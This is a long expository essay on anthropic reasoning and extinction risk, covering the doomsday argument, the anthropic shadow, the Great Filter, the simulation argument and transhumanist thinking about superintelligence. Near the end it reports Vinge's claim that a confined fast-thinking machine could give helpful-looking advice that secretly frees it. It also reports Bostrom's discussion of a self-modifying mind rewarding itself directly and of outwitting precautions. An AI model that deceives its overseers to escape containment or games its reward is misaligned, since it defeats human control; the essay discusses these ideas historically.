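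These replies show that several quick refutations fail, but not that we are entitled to treat ourselves as a random draw in the first place. Bostrom called the principle behind this step the Self-Sampling Assumption. Under this principle, one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in one's reference class, the group of observers one could, for purposes of reasoning, have been. The rule only sets the probability of having a given birth rank for each possible total number of humans, and a Bayesian needs some value for this probability. It does not require anyone to believe that a lottery assigned souls to bodies.

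### Whether our existence is already evidence

The Dutch philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks suggested in 1992 that doomsday reasoning leaves out the fact that you exist at all, which you know before you consider when you live. You are more likely to exist if more people are ever born. Bostrom later called this idea, that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, the Self-Indication Assumption. In 1994 Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page showed that its effect exactly cancels that of the doomsday argument.

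In Bostrom's example, the odds for the smaller total start at 5 to 95. The larger total contains a thousand times more people, so the news that you exist makes it a thousand times more favoured:

5 to 95 becomes 5 to 95,000, or about 0.005 percent for the smaller total

Your birth rank is then a thousand times more probable on the smaller total:

5 to 95,000 becomes 5,000 to 95,000, which is 5 percent

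You end up with the probability you had before you thought about your existence or your birth rank.

Whether this is a solution depends on why we should accept the first step. Olum defended that step with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If you began with even odds, you will conclude that heads is 99 percent likely, because only one room in a hundred would have such a low number on tails. On Olum's view, before you see your number you should think tails about 99 percent likely, because it provides so many more places for you to be. Seeing the number then returns you to even odds.

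Olum supported this with an experiment that anyone could run. A scientist with a large pool of volunteers tosses a coin, then randomly chooses ten of them on heads or a thousand on tails and puts each in a numbered room. Everyone agrees that being chosen is good evidence for tails. In another version, she promises you a room however the coin falls. Being in a room is then no evidence either way, and a low room number is strong evidence for heads. Olum argued that God's coin toss resembles the random version, because everybody in the rooms can reason in the same way. In the other version, only a few of the thousand can have a guarantee. He saw no reason to think that any of us had a guaranteed place in the world.

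Bostrom rejected the comparison. He thought the Self-Indication Assumption would be right if a messenger had picked someone at random from all possible people and then checked whether that person existed. The messenger could have found that the person did not exist, but you could never have learned that you don't. For Bostrom, the sample includes only observers who actually exist. Olum had already answered a similar objection, arguing that a volunteer in a room also can't observe that she was left out, yet her selection is still evidence. The analogy works if we can think of possible people as waiting in a pool, which is what critics of the assumption doubt.

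Bostrom's better-known objection to the self-indication assumption is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physical evidence favours neither, but a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true. In the doomsday argument, taking our birth rank into account cancels the assumption's preference for more observers. Here the preference remains, because we don't know our birth rank among all observers in the universe. If one of the theories implied an infinite universe, anyone who accepted the assumption would have to be certain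 that theory was true.

Most people find this hard to accept, but Olum accepted it, provided that the two theories are equally likely before we count observers. He added that perhaps they never are, and that we should distrust a theory in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. He compared this with a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises ten tomorrow. You would refuse even if the stranger promised ten million, so your trust must shrink at least as fast as the promise grows. This discount helps with cosmology, but if we also applied it to forecasts of the human population, it would cancel the extra weight that the Self-Indication Assumption gives to a long future, and the doomsday shift would return. A defender has to explain why the discount applies to universes but not to human history.

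Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, judged Olum's defence of the assumption unsuccessful. They also denied that rejecting the assumption requires accepting the doomsday argument, which returns the dispute to the question of the reference class.

### Which observers to count

Leslie thought that the choice of reference class was mostly harmless. If you want to know how long two-armed humans will last, you count two-armed humans, and if you are also interested in their much-altered descendants, you count those too. The choice is like deciding, before drawing from an urn, whether to count pink balls as red.

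Bostrom showed that the freedom to choose which people to count causes problems. If you count only people born on the day you were born or later, you are at the very beginning of the class and should expect humanity to end almost at once. Leslie's answer, which he credited to Carter, was that the starting probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is so tiny that no alarming result follows. But Bostrom gave another example that this answer does not resolve. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. You get different answers depending on whether you apply the argument to all humans or only to those who know about Crick and Watson. The event and its starting probability are the same in both cases, so adjusting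 that probability cannot reconcile the answers.

Intelligent beings on other planets raise a similar difficulty. Imagine a million civilizations that each contain 200 billion people, and a million that each contain 200 trillion. You know that you are among the first 200 billion people in yours. Both kinds of civilization contain equally many such people, so your early position is no evidence of which kind you belong to. Here the Self-Sampling Assumption itself leaves the original probability unchanged, as Dieks also saw, because you have to count everybody in the class. The doomsday argument still applies in practice, because if we don't know what proportion of civilizations are short-lived, our early position is a reason to think that the proportion is higher than we supposed.

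Leslie himself also had doubts about the comparison with an urn. The number of balls in an urn is settled before anyone draws one. If the world is indeterministic, the number of future humans may not be settled yet, and Leslie believed that the argument works smoothly only if that number is settled, or as good as settled. A variation on Olum's example of the volunteers might explain why. Suppose the scientist has to fill the first ten rooms before the coin is tossed, and only then learns whether she needs the other 990. When she fills the first ten, she can't give you an equal chance of being in each room that will be used, because she doesn't yet know how many there will be.

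Bostrom denied that determinism matters. He was concerned with what a person should believe, and someone can be just as uncertain about a coin that has already landed as about one still in the air. He also pointed out that we can test the Self-Sampling Assumption by supposing the world is deterministic and asking whether the assumption's results are then acceptable. If they aren't, indeterminism can't be the whole problem.

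### Why Bostrom thought the argument inconclusive

Bostrom tested the assumption in this way in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) and again in *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002), which Routledge published in a series of outstanding dissertations. *Anthropic Bias* is about the observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only worlds or histories with observers can be observed. Bostrom treated the doomsday argument as one case within a general theory of such biases.

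In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagined Adam and Eve as the first two humans, who know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve has a child, they will turn out to be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, whereas if she doesn't, they are certain to be the first two. If the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half and Eve counts all the possible descendants in her reference class, she has to conclude that her chance of becoming pregnant is less than one in a billion.

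In another version, Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Adam can now expect the deer with near certainty, although the ordinary chance is one in ten thousand. Bostrom argued that Adam's resolution does not cause a deer to appear. If Adam tried the experiment, he would almost certainly find that none did, even though he had been rational to expect one given what he knew. Bostrom thought this removed the worst of the paradox, but he still found it too strange that Adam and Eve should have such beliefs. Olum considered all these examples a good reason to reject the reasoning that produces them.

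The urn analogy also has a gap. Someone who has drawn a ball but not yet looked at it can say what number they expect, which is why the example can be persuasive. Nobody is ever in the equivalent position for birth rank, where they would know everything about the dangers to humanity but nothing about how many people have already lived. Bostrom tried to construct such a situation using alien civilizations, but found that it failed because the person in it would still know his rank within the human species. Someone who does not already feel that birth rank is like a random draw is free to reject the analogy.

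Bostrom's own solution was to apply the sampling rule to observer-moments, short stretches of an observer's life, and to allow different moments to have different reference classes. If Eve's class when she decides includes only the moments that she and Adam are living through, her early position is equally certain whether or not she goes on to have descendants. Her position is therefore not evidence for either outcome, and her chance of pregnancy stays at one half. Similarly, people alive today can leave those who may live in the distant future out of their class, and their birth rank then no longer makes an early end to humanity more probable.

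In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom described the argument as inconclusive rather than refuted. He conceded that he had nothing further to say to someone who was willing to accept the strange results about Adam and Eve. He also thought that the choice of a reference class contains a subjective element that no theory can remove, so two reasonable people with the same evidence about nuclear war and disease could arrive at different probabilities of extinction. This explains why the doomsday argument has persuaded some careful people but not others.

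### Later answers

The philosophers Darren Bradley and Branden Fitelson asked how strongly a low birth rank supports one hypothesis over another, rather than which hypothesis is more probable given the evidence. This approach separates the part of the argument that depends on sampling from the part that depends on the dangers, and it works without assuming an upper limit on the number of humans. It doesn't show whether the sampling assumption is correct.

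*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a related argument, based on how much influence people alive today have over the future. Sagan had called the present a "time of perils", in which a species first becomes able both to destroy itself and to secure its future by settling other planets. If humanity survives this period and spreads, the people alive now will have been among the most important who ever lived. It would be surprising to be in that position, which seems to be a reason to expect that humanity will not survive the period. Someone who rejects the original argument on the grounds that birth rank is not a random draw has to decide whether the same objection works for influence.

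The Self-Indication Assumption is the most complete reply to the original doomsday argument because it exactly cancels the shift in probability, whatever the starting probability. But anyone who uses it must either accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion or find a principled reason to reject it. Bostrom's reply avoids this problem, though it proves less. On either view, the probability of extinction returns to what the evidence about particular dangers supports, and the increase from 5 to 40 percent that Leslie described in his article has no secure basis.

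## Observation selection, the Great Filter and the simulation argument

In his 2002 article, Bostrom described two ways of estimating humanity's chances of survival. The direct method is to assign a probability to each possible disaster and subtract the total from one. The indirect method starts from general facts, such as how long life on Earth has lasted or the absence of visible aliens, and requires far fewer guesses about future technology. The doomsday argument, which treats our birth rank as a random draw, is an indirect argument, but Bostrom thought it was a mistake to apply it to our actual situation. He also discussed three other indirect arguments that don't treat birth rank this way.

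### Whether survival shows that we are safe

Life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years, which seems to show that disasters capable of sterilizing the planet are very rare. Bostrom's warning against this inference becomes more precise if we compare two universes, each with an enormous number of planets on which life begins. In the safer universe, random disasters sterilize a planet once every four billion years on average. In the more dangerous one, they do so every 400 million years. If the average interval is τ, the probability that life on a planet survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). For four billion years this gives:

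safer universe: e^(−1) ≈ 37 percent

more dangerous universe: e^(−10) ≈ 0.005 percent, or about 1 in 22,000

If both universes have enough planets, observers will appear in each, and all of them will look back on four billion years without a sterilizing disaster. But the chance that life on their planet will end in the next 100 million years is about 2.5 percent in one universe and 22 percent in the other.

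Bostrom wondered whether something else about our situation might show how often natural disasters sterilize planets. If they did so very often, perhaps we should expect to find ourselves living earlier, as more primitive humans. He left this open in 2002 because the answer depends on which observers we should count, the same problem he had met in the doomsday argument.

Three years later, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a clue of this kind in the date of the Earth's formation. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the planet. A team of physicists had answered that natural cosmic-ray collisions would almost certainly have triggered any such disaster already. But even if such disasters were common, anyone able to make this argument would live on a planet that had so far escaped them.

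For most of the dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom could avoid the bias by looking at objects other than the Earth. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, which Leslie had worried about. The bubble of destruction would expand at the speed of light, so we could never see it destroy anything before it reached us.

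If vacuum decay were frequent, however, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late. With an average interval of one billion years, a region would be about 400 times less likely to survive for nine billion years after the Big Bang than for three billion. Almost all observers would live on planets that had formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom compared the Earth's formation date, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, with an estimate of how many habitable planets had formed at each date. They ruled out an average interval of less than 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and of less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence.

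They then used the physicists' estimate that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least a thousand times more often than accelerators. This put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. This limit does not apply to nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that most disasters can strike a planet only after it has formed. If observers need 4.6 billion years to evolve, planets that formed early or late have to escape asteroids for equally long, so frequent asteroids would reduce both groups in the same proportion. We therefore cannot infer how common asteroids are from the Earth's formation date. The inference works only for something that also prevents planets from forming, as vacuum decay would. In the extended version of their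 paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the formation date only for vacuum decay.

Kent also denied that an annual risk of one in a trillion was reassuringly small. With six billion people alive, that risk means an expected 0.006 deaths a year. If we add the 500 trillion future lives in Sagan's calculation, the expected loss rises to about 500 lives a year. Kent, who also considered future generations, thought the risk was far higher than established policy allowed for hazards such as radiation.

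### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that a species has some chance of surviving. Suppose that in a given million years a planet has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that its people have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of these and on all 500 planets without one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 1 in 11, will find an eruption in their past, though the true probability is 5.5 times as high. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and his colleagues thought we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

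The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denied that it reveals a bias in our estimates. Suppose a geologist finds k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal. If P is the unknown probability of an eruption in each period, and Q is the known probability of surviving one, the probability of any particular sequence of this kind is:

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

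The last factor is the same whatever P is, so it does not favour high values of P over low ones. The record is most probable if P equals k/n, the frequency the geologist observed. The figure of 1 in 11 is instead how often survivors will find an eruption if we already know that P is 50 percent. Anyone who uses it to correct our own record upwards ignores that life is more likely to last where eruptions are rare. According to Thomas, this effect cancels out the undercount among survivors.

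Thomas questioned whether it matters that we could never have observed our own extinction. He imagined a Martian who could have observed it and who studies the same geological record as a human geologist. Both know the same facts about the Earth, and he saw no reason why their estimates should differ.

This is persuasive for a single planet whose survival was uncertain. In the two universes described earlier, where somebody was practically certain to survive, the answer depends on the sampling assumptions from the doomsday debate. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers in both universes find the same record of survival, so that record favours neither universe. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours the safer universe, because about 8,000 times as many of its planets have observers. Thomas thought it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chances had to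 wait for philosophers to settle such questions.

If our survival does count as evidence, natural risks are low. Thomas discusses a 2019 calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on our species' 200,000-year history. Surviving that long supports an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. But it is a poor guide to the risks from new weapons and technologies. In 2002 Bostrom already considered these more dangerous than any natural hazard, so the argument about survival can't have made much difference to his overall estimate.

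### The Great Filter

Nobody has found signs of intelligent life beyond the Earth, although the universe is old and contains an enormous number of stars. Scientists call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson began to use it as evidence about humanity's future, in messages to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Some members suggested that advanced beings might lose interest in space. In *The Great Filter*, a message that also answered Bostrom, Hanson (1996) replied that even people absorbed in virtual worlds would want more hardware to run them on, and that one individual who wanted to expand would probably be enough for expansion to happen.

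Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that visibly alters much of the universe: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage and an explosion of colonization. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed all nine around any of the billion trillion stars in our past universe. At least one step must therefore be much harder than it looks. Hanson called whatever makes the whole path so improbable the Great Filter.

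In one version of his estimate there were eleven obstacles, and on average about one candidate in a hundred got past each:

(1/100)^11 = 1 in 10^22

That is one in ten billion trillion, which is small enough to explain what we see. One of the eleven obstacles was the danger that humanity would soon destroy itself, so if all of them were equally hard, our chance of surviving that danger would be 1 percent. Hanson stressed that they need not be equally hard. He expected most of the filter to lie in the evolution of life and intelligence, which would mean we had already passed most of it.

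If most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us, almost every civilization like ours fails. In *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) told the Extropians that they would then have only one chance in 10^20 of starting a wave of colonization, which he called "a truly terrifying prospect" for people who shared their hopes. He said they should become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters, and referred them to Leslie's *The End of the World* for a list.

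A filter in our future would have to be permanent. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) describes an example that Bostrom gave in a later article. Europe took about a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome, which is a short delay for a civilization that might last for millions. The filter would not have to be extinction, because a permanent ban on colonization would also explain why we see no other civilizations. It resembles an existential catastrophe in both respects, but the two ideas differ. If a superintelligence killed its makers and then spread across the galaxy, its makers would have suffered an existential catastrophe, but we might well see the results.

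### Hard steps and life on Mars

Hanson raised an obvious difficulty with a past filter in a draft he posted to the list on 22 August 1996. If some step in evolution normally takes trillions of years, why did it take only a few hundred million on Earth? He found the answer in work Carter had published in 1983.

Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the person will nearly always fail. In the rare cases where someone succeeds, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with another 0.24 hours left over at the end. Successful people open the fifth lock as quickly as the fourth, though it is ten times harder, because anyone who took much longer would have run out of time. In the same way, we could be here only if every hard step leading to us happened to go quickly, so the speed of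 a step on Earth doesn't show that it was easy.

The model also predicts that hard steps will be very roughly evenly spaced. The major changes in the fossil record occurred about half a billion to two billion years apart, which Hanson thought was a reasonable fit. He estimated that there had been seven to nine hard steps and that the Earth would remain habitable for about another 300 million years. He acknowledged that some of the timing might have other causes. For example, large complex cells appear in the record at about the time oxygen built up in the atmosphere, so they may have evolved earlier and stayed rare until then.

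In 1996 a team of scientists reported possible traces of single-celled life in a meteorite from Mars. Hanson explained why this could be bad news. If life had begun independently on two neighbouring planets, its origin would have to be fairly easy, and the filter would have to be somewhere else. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that the filter is mainly the origin of life, a 30 percent chance that it is a later step in evolution and a 10 percent chance that it lies ahead of us. An independent origin on Mars would eliminate the first possibility, and the chance that the filter lies ahead would rise to 25 percent:

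10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 25 percent

Finding many-celled organisms would rule out more of the past steps, which is why Bostrom said it would be "especially depressing". Life that had travelled between the two planets would tell us much less, since it would have begun only once. Most scientists now doubt that the meteorite contained traces of life.

The argument assumes that some advanced civilizations would spread and that we would notice. Sagan and the astronomer William Newman had suggested that only societies that lost their aggression and territorial ambitions would survive the nuclear age. Hanson replied that this would have to hold for almost every civilization, and that they had given no reason to expect it. He gave more weight to the possibility that fast travel between the stars is impossible. If so, our failure to see other civilizations would not suggest a threat to our survival, though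 our descendants would also be limited in how far they could go.

Later work has made the paradox less puzzling. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the usual calculations multiply single best guesses that might be wrong by many powers of ten. Suppose life is equally likely to begin on one suitable planet in ten or on so few that ours is the only one. Averaging these two estimates gives a universe crowded with life, but there is still a 50 percent chance that we are alone. We should not be surprised by an empty sky, and we do not need a future disaster to explain it. This does not rule out a filter ahead, but it leaves much less reason to suppose there is one.

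*Universal Doomsday* (2013) similarly finds that, in a universe with many civilizations, the doomsday argument supports only a mildly pessimistic conclusion for many reasonable starting probabilities.

In 2002, Bostrom was already cautious about Great Filter arguments. He listed several past steps that might be improbable enough to account for the filter, including the emergence of the first replicating molecules and the transition to complex cells. He concluded that, given what was then known about evolution, these arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our chances of becoming posthuman. He thought this would change dramatically if someone discovered life that had arisen independently on another planet.

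### The simulation argument

The third indirect argument was Bostrom's own. He wrote the first version in May 2001, and *Philosophical Quarterly* published it two years later. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, as announced on the Foresight Institute's website, argued against a "transhumanist dogma", the expectation that we may well become posthumans who simulate their ancestors. The published abstract uses "belief" instead.

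In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could complete the simulation in one second using at most about a millionth of its power. Posthumans could therefore run huge numbers of these ancestor-simulations if they wanted to.

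Let fP be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, fI the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as an original history, then:

fraction of people who are simulated = (fP × fI × N) ÷ (fP × fI × N + 1)

If only 1 percent of civilizations become posthuman, only 1 percent of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million, the product is 100 and the fraction is 100 ÷ 101, or about 99 percent. N could be far larger than a million, so the fraction will be close to one unless fP or fI is extremely small. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations like ours become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations,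 or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom thought that if we accept the third alternative, we should be nearly certain that we live in a simulation. A critic might reply that this repeats the doomsday argument, because it treats each of us as a random member of a large group. Bostrom had refused to draw a conclusion about extinction from that kind of reasoning, so the critic could fairly ask why he accepted it here.

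He answered that the doomsday argument treats us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. The simulation argument requires only that, when we have no information about which group we belong to, we match our confidence that we are in each group to its share of people. Suppose 60 percent of people carry a DNA sequence that has no detectable effects. Without a test, you should think there is a 60 percent chance that you carry it, even if you differ from the people who do in other ways.

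This answers the charge of inconsistency, but only if our experiences give us no clue about whether a computer produces them. For someone who believes that only living brains can be conscious, having any experiences at all is such a clue, because on that view simulated people have none. Bostrom assumed that consciousness does not require a living brain, while acknowledging that this was somewhat controversial.

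Two of the three alternatives involve risks to humanity. If almost no civilization becomes posthuman, we have little reason to think that ours will. Bostrom thought the most natural explanation would be extinction caused by some powerful technology, though not necessarily soon. He added that civilization might instead collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely.

If we live in a simulation, someone could shut it down. In 2002 Bostrom ranked this third among the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, behind nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology but ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. The people running the simulation might end it because of something we did or for unrelated reasons. In the 2003 paper he added that they might find that a posthuman civilization would take too much computing power to simulate, and stop when we were about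 to become one. He knew that some readers would think it frivolous to list this next to nuclear war, but he considered it dishonest to leave it out until somebody had refuted the argument.

The remaining alternative would also disappoint many transhumanists. If posthumans almost never simulate their ancestors, either they have lost interest or their societies reliably prevent them from doing so. Bostrom inferred that posthuman societies would then contain few wealthy, independent individuals who had human desires and were free to act on them.

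### The effect on Bostrom's 2002 estimate

Bostrom wrote that the indirect arguments together "add important constraints" to the direct study of technological risks, but said he did not have room to explain the details. He put the probability of an existential disaster at at least 25 percent and never said how much of that estimate came from the indirect arguments. Of the three indirect arguments, the simulation argument probably influenced the estimate most. It was the only one that added an entry to his list of disasters, and he called its conclusion pessimistic because it makes many attractive futures less likely.

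In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that, given our ignorance, we should divide our confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. A one-third probability that almost every civilization fails would put our own risk of failure above 25 percent, even without evidence about particular weapons or viruses. But this even split is only a personal judgement. Bostrom's principle applies to how we divide our confidence about which observer we are, and he denied that it generally requires us to divide our confidence among theories about the world in the same way.

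## How transhumanists came to worry about extinction

Many of the Extropians who read Hanson's messages about the Great Filter in 1996 hoped to live for centuries. They expected technology to stop ageing and to make almost everything cheap. Some had arranged to have their bodies frozen at death (cryonics) in the hope that future doctors could revive them. But a machine that could repair an old body atom by atom could also build weapons, and people might be unable to control a machine intelligent enough to cure every disease. Human extinction would rule out all the benefits of these technologies, so anyone who wanted them had a reason to study the dangers.

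Earlier enthusiasts had mostly seen science as a protection against extinction. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by the political theorists Bell and Taillandier, traces transhumanism to British socialist scientists after the First World War, although many other histories begin after 1945. One of these scientists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, thought that control over human biology could keep humanity from going "the way of the dodo and the kiwi". Russell, who later signed the 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, replied to Haldane in 1924 that unless people became kinder, technology would mainly make them better at harming one another.

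### Machines that design better machines

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, published an article about an "ultraintelligent machine." Such a machine would far surpass people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

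He began the article by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the sentence about the last invention but leaves out this condition. According to the writer James Barrat, Good noted in 1998 that he by then suspected the word "survival" in his opening claim should be "extinction".

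Good's argument shows that improvement could continue without human help, but not that it would be fast or large. If each improvement were only half as large as the one before, the gains would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and would never add up to more than twice the first. An explosion can happen only if improvements do not become harder to find so quickly.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He called this event the singularity, a word the mathematician John von Neumann had already used in conversation for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought that a machine like Good's would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits, and he named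 the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result.

He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, one of their days would give it about 2,700 years to plan:

1,000,000 days ÷ 365 days per year ≈ 2,740 years

Vinge argued that a confined machine that thought much faster than its makers would have time to devise helpful-looking advice that would also set it free. He didn't expect governments to prevent the singularity either, because even those that feared it would want the economic and military advantages of better machines. He preferred to increase human intelligence by linking people more closely to computers, though he didn't think this was safe. In 1993 he had predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but by 2023 no one had built a machine that surpassed people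 in every field.

### Drexler and gray goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler was concerned with machines that copy themselves. His central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that would position atoms one by one to build almost any structure that chemistry allows, including another assembler. Living cells already do something similar with a narrower range of materials. Drexler imagined one replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, the number doubles 36 times in ten hours:

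2^36 ≈ 69 billion replicators

This growth would make nanotechnology cheap, because nobody would have to build each machine separately, but also dangerous. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" that could live on almost anything might spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a threat his readers knew as the gray goo problem. He thought engineers could largely prevent accidents by designing replicators that cannot survive outside special conditions, so he worried more about deliberate misuse. A government with such machines could make enormous quantities of weapons, and it would no longer need its people if machines did all the work.

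Drexler's main defence was "active shields", tiny machines spread through the environment that would search for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The shields would have to be in place before anyone released the replicators, so he wanted responsible groups to reach the technology first and to develop it in sealed laboratories. He also urged engineers to work out designs before they had the tools to build them, so that they could recognize the dangers in time.

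Some of Drexler's admirers took the threat very personally. In the essay *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a nanotechnology enthusiast describes months of serious depression after reading Drexler's book, caused by worry that gray goo would destroy civilization.

Bostrom was not sure that shields would work. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), he raised the possibility that in a world with nanotechnology "offense has a decisive intrinsic advantage over defense". A shield fails if an attacker has even one kind of replicator that it doesn't recognize. A defender who is years ahead might still win, so both men cared a great deal about the order in which technologies arrive.

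The danger also depends on whether assemblers are possible. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that they are not. Bostrom wrote in his history that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though Bostrom was hardly neutral, since he had thanked Drexler in earlier work for discussions. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators, and that a runaway one would be difficult to make by accident. This makes accidental gray goo less likely, but it doesn't address Drexler's original worry that somebody might build weapons on purpose. Nobody has built a general assembler of the kind he described.

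### Descendants or replacements

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace humans and welcomed this. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that computers would match the human brain within a few decades and that robots would then surpass humans. He saw these robots as our descendants, who would carry on human culture without human bodies. He thought longer lives would be little comfort to people who spent them "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines", but that people could also join the machines by uploading their minds to computers. He described a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation one thin layer at a time, checking at each step that the patient notices no difference.

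This raises the question of what counts as extinction. Someone might see a takeover by conscious machines that value what we value as a change of generations. But if the machines are not conscious, as Leslie suspected, their takeover would leave a planet on which nobody enjoys anything. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) allowed for Moravec's view. He suggested in a footnote on the doomsday argument that future superhuman computers could be counted among humanity's successors, provided we did not think it a disaster for "something arguably superior" to take our place.

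Hanson considered a less friendly kind of succession in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 article in the Extropians' magazine. He asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to write artificial intelligence from scratch. A firm that needed a thousand engineers could copy one good engineer a thousand times. If the number of these uploads doubled every month, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year, and the economy probably could not grow as fast. Competition among copies would push their wages down towards the cost of the computers that ran them.

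Hanson's scenario doesn't require anyone to die, but most minds would live close to subsistence. Selection would also change what they wanted, because uploads willing to make many copies of themselves and work for very little would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson still expected them to value their lives. He thought ordinary people would do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them, because total wealth would rise. Bostrom was less comfortable with leaving values to this kind of competition, and later wrote a paper on how evolution might eliminate what we care about.

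### What a superintelligence would want

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom proposed a new branch of philosophy that would try to predict the future, with superintelligence as one of its subjects. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that somebody would create one within 40 years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defended a similar forecast, the first third of the next century, by comparing computers with the brain. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, with perhaps 5,000 connections each. If every connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal is worth about five operations, the brain's power is:

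10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second

Bostrom rounded his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest machines of the time performed about 10^12, so they had to become 100,000 times faster to match it. That takes about 17 doublings, or about 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. Moravec's estimate for the brain was about 1,000 times lower, which would bring the date forward by 15 years. Bostrom distrusted extrapolations of computer speed beyond about 15 years. The machines would also need the right software, which he hoped neuroscience would supply.

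If such a mind was only decades away, it mattered what it would try to do. Bostrom imagined one that understood its own workings and could rewire itself at will. If its builders promised it pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would soon see that it could give itself the pleasure directly, as strongly as it liked, and it would never work on the problem. Bostrom concluded that a stable mind of this kind needs a goal outside itself. If it ultimately wants the problem to be solved, then feeling pleased, or falsely believing that it has solved the problem, brings it no closer to that goal.

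This removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be idle, but it doesn't show that the machine would be good. A machine that cares only about physics could do great damage if people got in its way. Bostrom didn't spell out this danger in 1997, but he asked whether designers could make such a mind philanthropic, whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. He also warned against assuming that the laws of human motivation would apply to machines.

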